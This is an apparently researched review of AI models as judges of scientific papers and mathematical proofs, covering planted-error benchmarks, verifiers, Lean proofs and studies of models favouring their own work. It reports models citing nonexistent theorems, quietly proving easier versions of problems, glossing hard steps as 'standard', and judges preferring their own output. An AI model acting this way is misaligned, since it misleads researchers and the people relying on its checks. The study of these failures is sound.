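In October and November 2026, news outlets reported a similar success in medicine. The study behind these reports is a medRxiv preprint, not yet peer reviewed, from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* credits the journal *Science* in its opening lines but links to the preprint.

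Rust's team repeated a 2008 experiment with models in place of people. In the original, 607 human reviewers read reports of clinical trials without knowing that errors had been planted in them, and found 27% of the errors. The 15 models found between 53% and 96%, and Claude Opus 5.5 found the most. Because the models could have seen the old manuscripts in training, the team also planted the same 14 types of error in reports of randomised trials published in 2026. Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of these, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its score. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, an article for the Russian news site N+1, that GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%.

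The human score is easy to beat, although it seems realistic. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment, possibly the same one, in which reviewers found an average of three of the nine errors planted in trial manuscripts, and nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one. But the 2008 reviewers were writing ordinary reviews, and a reviewer who has already decided that a trial is worthless has little reason to list all its faults. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that tests of this kind have little in common with normal peer review in the life sciences.

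### Omissions

Judges did much worse on psychology papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten open-access papers, using a list of 62 error types that ranged from statistical slips to unsupported causal claims. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, found 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

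The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how one paper's main outcome was calculated, and a data transformation that another paper's meta-analysis needed.

All seven errors that no system found were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) and its assurance that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the psychologists tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. A careful human reviewer would probably ask about the omission.

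An altered number often contradicts something else in the paper, so a judge can find it by comparing two passages. A deletion may leave no contradiction, so the judge has to know what a paper of that kind should contain and check for each item. Litvak points to an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models had trouble identifying missing passages even when they had both the complete and the shortened document. In real oversight, the judge has no complete version to compare with. This is a serious weakness because leaving out failed analyses is one of the easiest ways to make a weak result look strong.

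Pooling the systems helped, but less than it could have, because they tended to miss the same errors. Together, the 11 systems Litvak lists missed seven errors, whereas independent judges with the same individual scores would almost certainly have found every one. Pooling also creates a lot to read, since the 11 systems made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, or 360 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. GPT-5.5 alone made 512. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were right, so the test measures recall but not precision.

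The commercial tool Refine.ink found 57 errors at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 found 71 at $0.30 per paper. However, Refine.ink found more of the errors that the best model had missed than any other system did. For a laboratory that already uses a strong model, a weaker judge that misses different errors can be a better purchase than another strong one.

### What running code and reading citations add

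A model that only reads a paper has to do any arithmetic itself and judge citations from memory. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested how much it helps to let judges run code and look up sources. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all newer than the judges' training data. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies, which contained 357 errors in total. Most altered copies had four errors, one each in the mathematics, the numbers, the citations and the general content.

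The errors came in three grades of severity. A subtle numerical error changed the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. A subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value from another paper, while a blatant one reversed that paper's conclusion. The strongest judges still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two smaller open models trained specifically to review papers found under 3% of all errors.

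To isolate the effect of tools, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same long instructions twice, once as a plain model and once inside Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. On the astrophysics papers, the agent found 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the plain model, and 71% of the mathematical errors, compared with 55%. It found them by writing short Python scripts to recompute the papers' numbers. On the machine-learning papers, where there was less to recompute, tools made no significant difference.

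When the researchers replaced the long instructions with a single sentence asking for a referee report, the same agent still had its tools but wrote no scripts, and it found only 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, about half as many as before. Even with the long instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have.

Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, always runs these checks. One part extracts mathematical statements and tests them with computer algebra, another recomputes numbers, and a third retrieves each cited paper and compares it with the citing paper's description of it. Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning it found 53%, while three judges that retrieved nothing found between 58% and 60%.

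The difference between the fields probably comes from what the models had learned in training. Of the 45 citation errors in the machine-learning papers, 14 could be caught with general knowledge of the field, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper, compared with only 4 of the 45 in the astrophysics papers. Among errors that seemed to require checking the cited source, the models also caught more in machine learning than in astrophysics. Retrieval therefore helps most in areas where a model learned least in training, which are likely to include small fields and recent results.

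The rest of Skepthical's advantage is less certain. Its higher scores may come partly from combining models from three companies. Given a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 69% of all errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, compared with 71% and 77% for Skepthical.

On the clean copies, most systems raised few false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of a judge's error reports that were clearly false, which differs from the false-positive rate in the earlier sections. For Skepthical, this share was 3% in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning, out of about 100 reports in each field. Reports about mathematics were false much more often. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, and they made up half of all false alarms. A researcher using such a judge can usually take its complaints about inconsistent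 text seriously, but many of its objections to equations are likely to be wrong.

### Why recall differs so much between tests

| Test | Papers | Known errors in each | Best judge | Its recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Policy evaluation | 1 | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |
| Rust's team, from Geekweek | Clinical trials, older set | Several | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 4 | GPT-5.5 | 81% |
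| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Usually 4 | Skepthical | 71% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 71% |

These differences greatly affect what share of the claims that pass are wrong. In the earlier example, 60% of claims are wrong and the judge rejects 10% of the correct ones. About 2% of the claims that pass are then wrong if the judge has 99% recall, compared with 33% if it has 71% recall.

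Some of the spread comes from the age of the models. GPT-5.5 and the models inside Skepthical are older than Codex 5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, and recall on CRED rose a lot in a few months. But age can't explain all of it, because the best models already found about 83% of the errors on CRED in February 2026, while none of the models Litvak ran in March found more than 60% of the errors in the psychology papers.

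The choice of errors probably explains much of the remaining difference. Litvak replaced the first set because it was too easy for models, so the final score partly reflects how hard Litvak wanted the test to be. CRED tests whether models detect errors from a defined list, so it may contain fewer of the omissions that every judge missed in psychology. The number of errors per paper may also matter, since recall on CRED was lower for papers with more than one.

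Instructions also have a large effect on how many errors a model finds. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test when given the one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37% when given the long instructions. GPT-5.5 found 61% of those errors both times, but the long instructions raised its recall on the machine-learning papers from 64% to 81%. A referee report normally covers a paper's main weaknesses, so a model might notice a wrong decimal and leave it out. Recall in such a test can therefore understate how many errors the model noticed.

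Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and asked four models for peer-review reports. The models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. When given the original articles, they recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of reviews, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. A published article can still deserve major revision, so these are not all false alarms. But a model that recommends one or the other for every article doesn't help an editor tell good papers from bad ones.

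How a system divides up the reading also affects how many errors it finds. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields and tested OpenAIReview, a program that has a model check a paper one passage at a time. The program keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims so the model can detect when page 20 contradicts page 3. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview found 72% of the planted errors, compared with 60% in a single reading. The gain was larger for faulty reasoning than for altered equations, presumably because an argument is often spread over several pages while a changed symbol is in one place.

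Nguyen and colleagues also released OpenAIReview to the public and collected votes on its comments in 1,360 reviews. Users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked. The most common complaints were about false positives and trivial points, which recall does not measure.

### Errors that authors admitted

In 2025, models found few of the errors that had led authors to correct or retract real papers. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors. They drew on withdrawn preprints and on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. More than 27,000 reports pointed to a specific place in a paper, but the researchers removed older papers, errors that a reader couldn't detect from the paper alone, and errors that the original authors had not acknowledged.

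OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Most other models found very few errors. Results also varied between runs. On average, o3 found 18% of the errors in a single attempt, but it found 38% in at least one of four attempts. It found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs within four attempts, but no duplicated images.

The scoring partly explains the low precision. Son and colleagues counted any report that wasn't on their list as false, even though a paper can have errors that nobody has reported. After experts studied some of the models' reports, they considered it unlikely that the unlisted ones were real errors. Judging from its recall and precision, o3 made roughly 300 reports per run. With only 91 errors on the list, its precision could not have exceeded about 30% even if it had found every one.

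A newer system did far better on part of the same benchmark. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer-science papers. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which coordinates many calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 89.7% of the errors. A single call to the same model found 55.2%.

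Jayaram and colleagues list these results next to SPOT's 21.1%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The 21.1% covers all types of error, including the duplicated images that o3 never found. SPOT also required a report to give the right location as well as the right error, while Google's scoring model accepted any report logically equivalent to the known error. A fairer comparison is o3's 63% on equations and proofs, although o3 had four attempts and was scored more strictly.

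The comparison between the single call and PAT is sounder, since both used the same papers and scoring. Still, they differ by only 10 errors, with 16 found by the single call and 26 by PAT. With so few errors, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 38% to 72% for the single call and 74% to 96% for PAT. PAT could also use Google Search, so it could in principle have found a withdrawal notice, though its designers included the search to catch invented papers and theorems.

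PAT divides a paper into segments with a common theme, such as a proof or a set of experiments, and gives each a computing budget according to how dense and difficult it is. Separate agents examine the segments, each with access to the full paper. A final agent removes duplicate findings, checks some of them against search results and writes the review. In one paper on Banach spaces, a standard object in mathematical analysis, the single call accepted a false statement about certain maps. PAT constructed a counterexample, which invalidated the paper's main theorem.

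Jayaram and colleagues explain why the simpler approach of running the same check many times and collecting everything it reports is a bad idea. Suppose a paper has one serious error, and each pass has a 10% chance of finding it and also raises about 10 false issues. After ten passes, someone has to read about 100 issues, with only about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that the real error is among them.

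Precision falls because repeated passes find the same real error again but may raise new false issues each time. The drop is steeper for a better judge. Suppose each pass has a 50% chance of finding the error and raises 10 new false issues. On average, about 5% of the issues from one pass are real. Ten passes almost certainly find the error, but they also raise 100 false issues, so precision falls to about 1%. The benefit of repetition also depends on the model. The models in SPOT rarely found the same errors twice, whereas Litvak ran newer models three times and gained nothing.

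Google tested PAT with authors submitting to two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). Authors could run it once on their paper before the submission deadline. PAT, then using an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey, 97% of the 124 STOC authors and 92% of the 733 ICML authors who responded said they would use it again. One author had missed a bug for months, and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages.

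PAT helped 12% of STOC respondents and 35% of ICML respondents find a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML papers had more such errors because machine-learning authors are less strict about proofs. PAT's review also led 31% of ICML respondents to run new experiments, and some of them may be among the 35% who found errors.

These figures come only from authors who chose to answer, and those who got something useful were probably more likely to do so. Even in this group, only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said that the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The developers had not solved the problem of false claims that a proof was wrong. Authors could tolerate these claims because they knew their own papers well enough to dismiss a bad objection. If a laboratory uses the same judge to filter papers nobody has read, nobody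 knows the papers well enough to do this.

### When models score the judges

Most of these tests are partly circular, because one model decides whether another found the error. This is less of a problem when there is an answer key, because the scoring model is given a description of the known error and only has to decide whether the review mentions it, which is much easier than finding the error. The scoring model can still mistakenly accept a vague complaint as a match or reject a correct explanation because the wording is unfamiliar.

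The researchers guarded against such mistakes in different ways. Jayaram and colleagues had one of the paper's authors check every grade, which is the most thorough method here but practical only for a small test. In SPOT, the scoring model, GPT-4.1, only compared descriptions of errors, and a report with the wrong location could not count. Litvak relied on a model and checked a few cases by hand, after an earlier version of the scoring proved too crude. Litvak did not check all 100 planted errors by hand, so a few may not be real errors.

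Rust's team had two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, score each review against a fixed answer key, without telling them who wrote it. Anthropic made both scoring models and Opus 5.5, which scored highest. The answer key limits the effect of any preference for writing like their own, but a scoring model from another company would have been a better safeguard.

Zubeldia and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google vote on each match. The three models agreed in 93.5% of cases. When the panel's verdict was uncertain, its Anthropic model judged the match again with access to the full paper. This second review overturned only 2.7% of all verdicts. However, models can agree because they make the same mistake, and the human check covered only one paper. Models also planted the errors, so the test may underrepresent the kinds of error that models rarely produce.

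False alarms are harder to score because there is no answer key for an unaltered paper. The scoring model has to judge whether a complaint is true, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the complaints instead. Zubeldia and colleagues had a program recompute disputed numbers and gave models the cited papers to check disputed citations. For disputed mathematics, they used Skepthical's mathematics module, so Skepthical's complaints about equations were checked by the module that helped produce them. This may be one reason for Skepthical's low share of false alarms.

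Without an answer key, the circularity can affect an entire comparison. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than expert ones, but Li notes that they had ChatGPT compare the human reviews with those by Claude Opus. Critics argue that AI models think alike, so ChatGPT may prefer a review because it raises the points ChatGPT would have raised. King and Worthington also asked former editors to choose between reviews, which avoids that problem. Li objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would, so they could not judge the depth of the scientific criticism.

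## Mathematical proofs: expert graders, model graders and proof assistants

Mathematics is the clearest test of AI judges, because the reference labels don't have to come from another model. Expert referees can read a proof line by line, and for some results a proof assistant can check every step. A proof is also supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, unlike most empirical papers. But experts disagree about some proofs, and only a small share of proofs are written in a form that a proof assistant can read.

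### Grading with the official solution

Many studies of proof grading use competition problems because these come with official solutions and marking schemes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as using a lemma without justifying it, in the official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

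To compare graders, the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for grades on a scale:

kappa = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. The weights grow with the square of the difference in points, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

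The two experts had an agreement score of 0.76 with each other. All the models that had the official solution and the marking scheme scored below 0.70, which Ospanov and colleagues cite as an acceptable minimum for automated marking in education. Without this help, the best model scored 0.53. Even with the official solution, three of the four models they studied most closely gave grades that were too high by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 7. This may be because the faulty solutions were edited copies of the official ones, so most of their lines matched. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these four and may well grade better.

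Ospanov and colleagues improved grading by some of the models by having them argue for each possible grade in turn and then rate how fair each argument was, with more attempts for the grades that looked promising. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from about 0.46 to 0.63, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four models, stayed at 0.66. The method requires an official solution.

Deciding only whether a proof passes is easier than choosing a grade. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) counted 6 or 7 points as a pass and gave every judge a reference solution. On 200 olympiad proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders 87.5% of the time and cost $0.32 for the whole set. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and cost $32.45. The difference in agreement could be due to chance, and GPT-OSS averaged 85.1% over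 four runs. The human graders failed 71.5% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them 71.5% of the time.

Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on a full set of 1,000 proofs. When two of the three had to approve a proof, the panel caught about 84% of the failing proofs and wrongly rejected 9% of the good ones. Requiring all three to approve raised these figures to 93% and 22%, but human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three approved.

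The reference solution saves a judge much of the mathematics. It shows which step is hardest, so the judge can look for that step in the candidate proof instead of having to work out whether a doubtful claim is true, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Grayzel cites a similar study by Naik and colleagues in which judges had no reference solutions, and cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than the strongest ones. In Grayzel's own tests, where every judge had the solution, the best cheap judges matched the strongest ones.

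A reference solution is probably less useful for judging a proof that takes a different route, and it can make weak models worse at grading. Ospanov and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B graded worse with the official solution than without it, apparently because they couldn't follow it.

New research has no reference solution, so Grayzel does not claim that the results transfer to proofs without one. Graders that rely on a reference solution are most useful in benchmarks, where somebody already knows the answer even if the problem comes from real research. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks, built from papers at the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. A model receives the definitions and earlier results that it needs and has to prove a statement from the paper. The verifier, which is also given the published proof,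 collects four verdicts from a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, and accepts the new proof if at least three are favourable.

This verifier agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct. The paper's introduction describes these proofs as held-out, but a later section describes tuning the verifier's prompt on them, so its accuracy on new proofs could be lower. At a 10% error rate, the verifier would misgrade about 30 of the benchmark's 300 tasks. The two best systems, GPT-5.6 Pro and Google's own Colosseum, are nine tasks apart, so the verifier's mistakes could have determined which ranked first.

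Paparas and colleagues also tested whether models could judge proofs without seeing the published one. They ran Colosseum on two Gemini models, which solved 162 and 165 tasks, and had one model criticise the other's proof to decide which to submit. On 107 tasks exactly one of the two proofs was correct, and this method chose the correct one 103 times. However, Gemini models wrote the proofs, chose between them and graded the choice, so the test would not reveal a mistake they all share. The researchers also found that a model judged its own proofs poorly.

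### Screening proofs of open problems

For an open problem, the judge has no reference solution, so someone has to check its verdicts afterwards. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 conjectures then marked open in Thomas Bloom's online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The team had too few experts to read 700 answers, so a verifier inside Aletheia screened them first. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 passed.

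Human graders could clearly mark 200 of the 212 answers as right or wrong. They found 137, or 68.5%, fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 solved the intended problem, and the literature already contained solutions to nine of these. The remaining four seemed new, though the experts thought none of them would make a research paper on its own.

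*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include literature searches as well as proofs and the 700 were never confirmed to be open. The screening saved the team from reading 488 answers, but nobody knows how many of those were correct.

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it and one marked it wrong. The proof justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". The four considered these theorems standard enough, but the fifth found the step too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

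A later system has a much better record. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system whose agents plan, write and check proofs. Domain experts gave it 18 research projects with no known solution, and it solved five. Its verifier receives the problem and the finished proof but none of the prover's working. It first compares the original problem word by word with what the proof establishes, because models sometimes change a quantifier or add an assumption and then prove an easier theorem. Next it checks that the proof covers the whole problem, looks up every citation, and checks that the intermediate claims together imply the main one. It checks the proof line by line only if the proof passes all these earlier checks.

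In runs with GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts confirmed all 17. The verifier was a fresh session of the model that had written the proofs, so the model was judging its own work. In earlier versions of the system, An and colleagues had found that such a verifier often missed subtle flaws, so the structured checks probably helped.

Seventeen proofs are a small sample. A verifier that was wrong in 16% of its acceptances would still have about a 5% chance of being right on all 17. The accepted proofs also come from only a few projects, which makes the uncertainty larger.

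An and colleagues report no expert review of the 197 rejected proofs, so it is unclear how many correct proofs the verifier turned down. It made no mistakes if all 197 were wrong, but if 17 of them were correct, it rejected half of the correct proofs. Many of the problems are famously hard, so most of the rejected proofs probably were wrong. A laboratory that only wants results it can trust may not mind losing some correct proofs, since the main consequence is having to run more attempts. But it can't use the 17 acceptances to estimate how often the prover succeeds.

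| Judge | Had a reference solution | Proofs accepted | Share that humans failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayzel, two of three judges approve | Yes | About 418 | 26% |
| Grayzel, all three judges approve | Yes | About 310 | 15% |
| Aletheia's verifier | No | 200 with a clear grade | 69% |
| QED's verifier | No | 17 | 0% |

These shares depend on the fraction of candidate proofs that were wrong, which was about two thirds in Grayzel's set and is unknown in the other two. If 197 of 214 candidates were wrong, as they may have been for QED, Grayzel's strictest panel would accept about 13 wrong proofs and 13 correct ones. QED's verifier had no reference solution, but it used a stronger model and far more computing, and it accepted no wrong proofs. Aletheia's poor result is also from 2025 and came from an older model and less precisely worded problems.

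### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. The first batch, in February 2026, had ten problems. Scientific American reported that when the organisers tried them on AI models, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. One of the two resembled an existing proof.

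Unreleased models did better. OpenAI judged at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It had initially judged its attempt at problem 2 likely to be correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions.

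The first batch was hard to check. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimates in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved perhaps eight of the problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Models sometimes cited a real result as if it were stronger than it is, or made the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

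For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for four systems, which produced 39 solutions to ten new problems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. By the editors' decisions, 17 solutions passed, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected.

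The referees repeatedly noticed that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail but the hardest ones only briefly. One solution to problem 8, in tropical geometry, gave the easy parts in detail but covered the crucial step with a vague paragraph about standard arguments, citing works that were important in the field but irrelevant to the claim.

This habit can mislead a judge that checks a proof line by line, because nearly every line is correct. It also means that a judge has to know the field to tell whether an appeal to "standard" theorems is justified. Most readers accepted such an appeal in Aletheia's solution to problem 1051, but in the tropical geometry solution it took the place of a missing proof. QED tries to prevent this by requiring the prover to mark its hardest original steps and write them out in full. When An and colleagues removed this rule on two problems, the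 prover worked out the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half.

Some failures were easy to recognise because the model said its solution was incomplete. Other solutions relied on false citations. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem, for essentially the theorem it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem. Its solution to problem 5 cited a result as holding for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one (there can be exceptions with total probability zero). Handling these exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

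ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117. The referees met for two days at Harvard to grade its solutions and those of the other systems. In one solution to problem 8, the cited papers didn't support the central claim, and the referees spent a long time working out whether it was true. They concluded that it probably was, but that proving it would take substantial work.

### What a proof assistant checks

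A proof assistant checks the steps of a proof, so referees don't have to. One simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, someone first has to define "even", for example by saying that a whole number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. They then use this definition to state the theorem and prove it. If m = a + a and n = b + b, the proof uses a + b as the k for m + n, because m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step from the definition and the rules of arithmetic to this equation, including steps that look standard.

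In a long proof, each result rests on earlier ones that the kernel has also checked. An author can leave a gap by writing the placeholder "sorry", but Lean reports it. Someone inspecting a finished proof therefore looks for placeholders and for extra axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. *From Solvers to Research* describes LeanMarathon, a system that formalised seven theorems related to Erdős problems without placeholders.

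The kernel can't check whether the definitions match what people mean. If the definition above allowed k to be a fraction, every whole number would be even, and Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even. Real mistakes are harder to spot. For instance, Lean's usual division gives 0 when the divisor is 0, so a formal statement can cover cases its author never considered.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with formal statements, had to drop a version of Vaught's conjecture for a similar reason. The conjecture is, roughly, that the number of different countable structures satisfying a given set of axioms is either at most countable or as large as the number of points on a line. But if one assumes the continuum hypothesis, no size lies between these two, so a version that only compares sizes becomes trivial. Lean would accept that short proof, even though we would learn nothing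 about the structures from it.

Aletheia's results show how common the problem can be. Of its 63 technically correct solutions, 50 didn't answer the intended question, and formalising the same misreadings would have produced 50 valid but useless theorems. For problem 75, the database had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but the wording was wrong, which only outside experts noticed.

One remedy is to have experts settle the formal statements first. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 open problems and counts a problem as solved only if a model proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty. Every model gets the same ones, so people need to check the statements only once. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, about two, with a budget of $300 per problem.

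A formal proof also can't establish that a result is new or worth having. Aletheia's solution to problem 397 was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089. Feng and colleagues found that searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking correctness. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to four as they and other readers found earlier work, but none was removed for being wrong. In the second batch of First Proof, several correct solutions to problem 2, which Lean would have accepted, closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, down to its labels, without properly crediting it.

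Formal proofs of important new results became more common during 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that on 1 August OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates.

A formal proof is especially valuable when a theorem says that something is impossible. For example, a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 would have to give a method for multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and also show that no method can do better. Testing programs could never confirm the second part, because it covers every possible algorithm, including ones that nobody has thought of. If both parts are proved in Lean, readers don't have to trust the author's reasoning or follow the whole argument.

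They still have to read the formal definition of the exponent. It has to specify which operations count and what kind of numbers the matrices contain, and it has to cover all algorithms, since a lower bound for a restricted class would be a much weaker theorem. Checking the definition is far less work than refereeing the proof. The exponent describes only how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, so the theorem wouldn't show whether such a method is faster on matrices that people use.

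### Partly formal proofs

Much of research mathematics still lacks the formal libraries that a Lean proof would need. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note that formalising research can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. They propose keeping the structure of a formal proof but writing it in ordinary mathematical English.

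A model first rewrites the proof as a set of small modules. Each module has its own premises, conclusion and argument, and lists the other modules it relies on. Circular dependencies are not allowed. A model then checks each module separately, assuming that the ones it relies on are correct. Another step collects the objections and sets aside those too minor to matter. The whole process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

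One olympiad solution proved early on that a set couldn't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow because the set could contain 1 and −2. The rewritten proof stated the early result as a premise right beside the argument that misused it, and the checker caught the mistake.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 100 mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed errors. With GPT-5.4 mini, the method found more of the errors than a judge that read the whole paper at once, and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. But even after eight runs, both approaches missed roughly 40% of the errors.

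They also used 16 solutions from the second batch of First Proof on which the referees agreed. The referees had identified 24 errors in these solutions. With GPT-5.5, one run of the new method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for ordinary judging, a difference of about three errors. Precision was almost the same, at 77% and 76%. Repeating the check raised the share of errors the new method found to 71% but barely helped the ordinary judge. A judge needs to find only one serious error to reject a proof, so the share of flawed proofs it rejects may be higher than the share of errors it finds. Leaving out the solutions that referees disagreed about probably made the test easier.

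The rewriting step has a problem similar to the one with formal statements. If the model fills a gap or corrects a claim while rewriting, the checker approves an argument that the original author never made. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the two versions and repair any differences, and their results on competition proofs were worse without this comparison. A language model still makes the comparison and checks the modules, so the method can't guarantee that a proof is correct. Barkallah and colleagues consider full formalisation the stronger check wherever it is feasible.

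## Experiments on whether models favour their own work

Self-judgement seemed to work well for QED's proofs but poorly for those in TCS-BENCH. Results like these are hard to compare because "favouring one's own work" can mean three different things.

A model shows *self-preference* if it tends to choose its own text over an alternative that is at least as good. It shows *self-attribution bias* if it tends to rate the same item more favourably when the item is presented as its own work. It has a *self-correction blind spot* if it fails to fix an error in its own answer that it would fix in someone else's.

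These effects do harm at different stages of research. The blind spot matters while an AI system is drafting, because an early mistake can carry through to the conclusion. Self-attribution bias can inflate the score a system gives its own finished draft. Self-preference can skew a judge's choice between papers by different models.

### Choosing between two texts

In one of the best-known early experiments, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person, and chose the better one. In a separate test, it had to identify its own. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time.

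To find out whether recognition caused the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries had grown roughly in proportion. The researchers accept that this correlation doesn't prove causation. The judgements were also noisy, with GPT-4 reversing 25% of its choices and Llama 2 reversing 89% when the two summaries swapped places.

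A news summary has no correct answer, so a model that prefers its own may simply have written the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, which have checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The researchers looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

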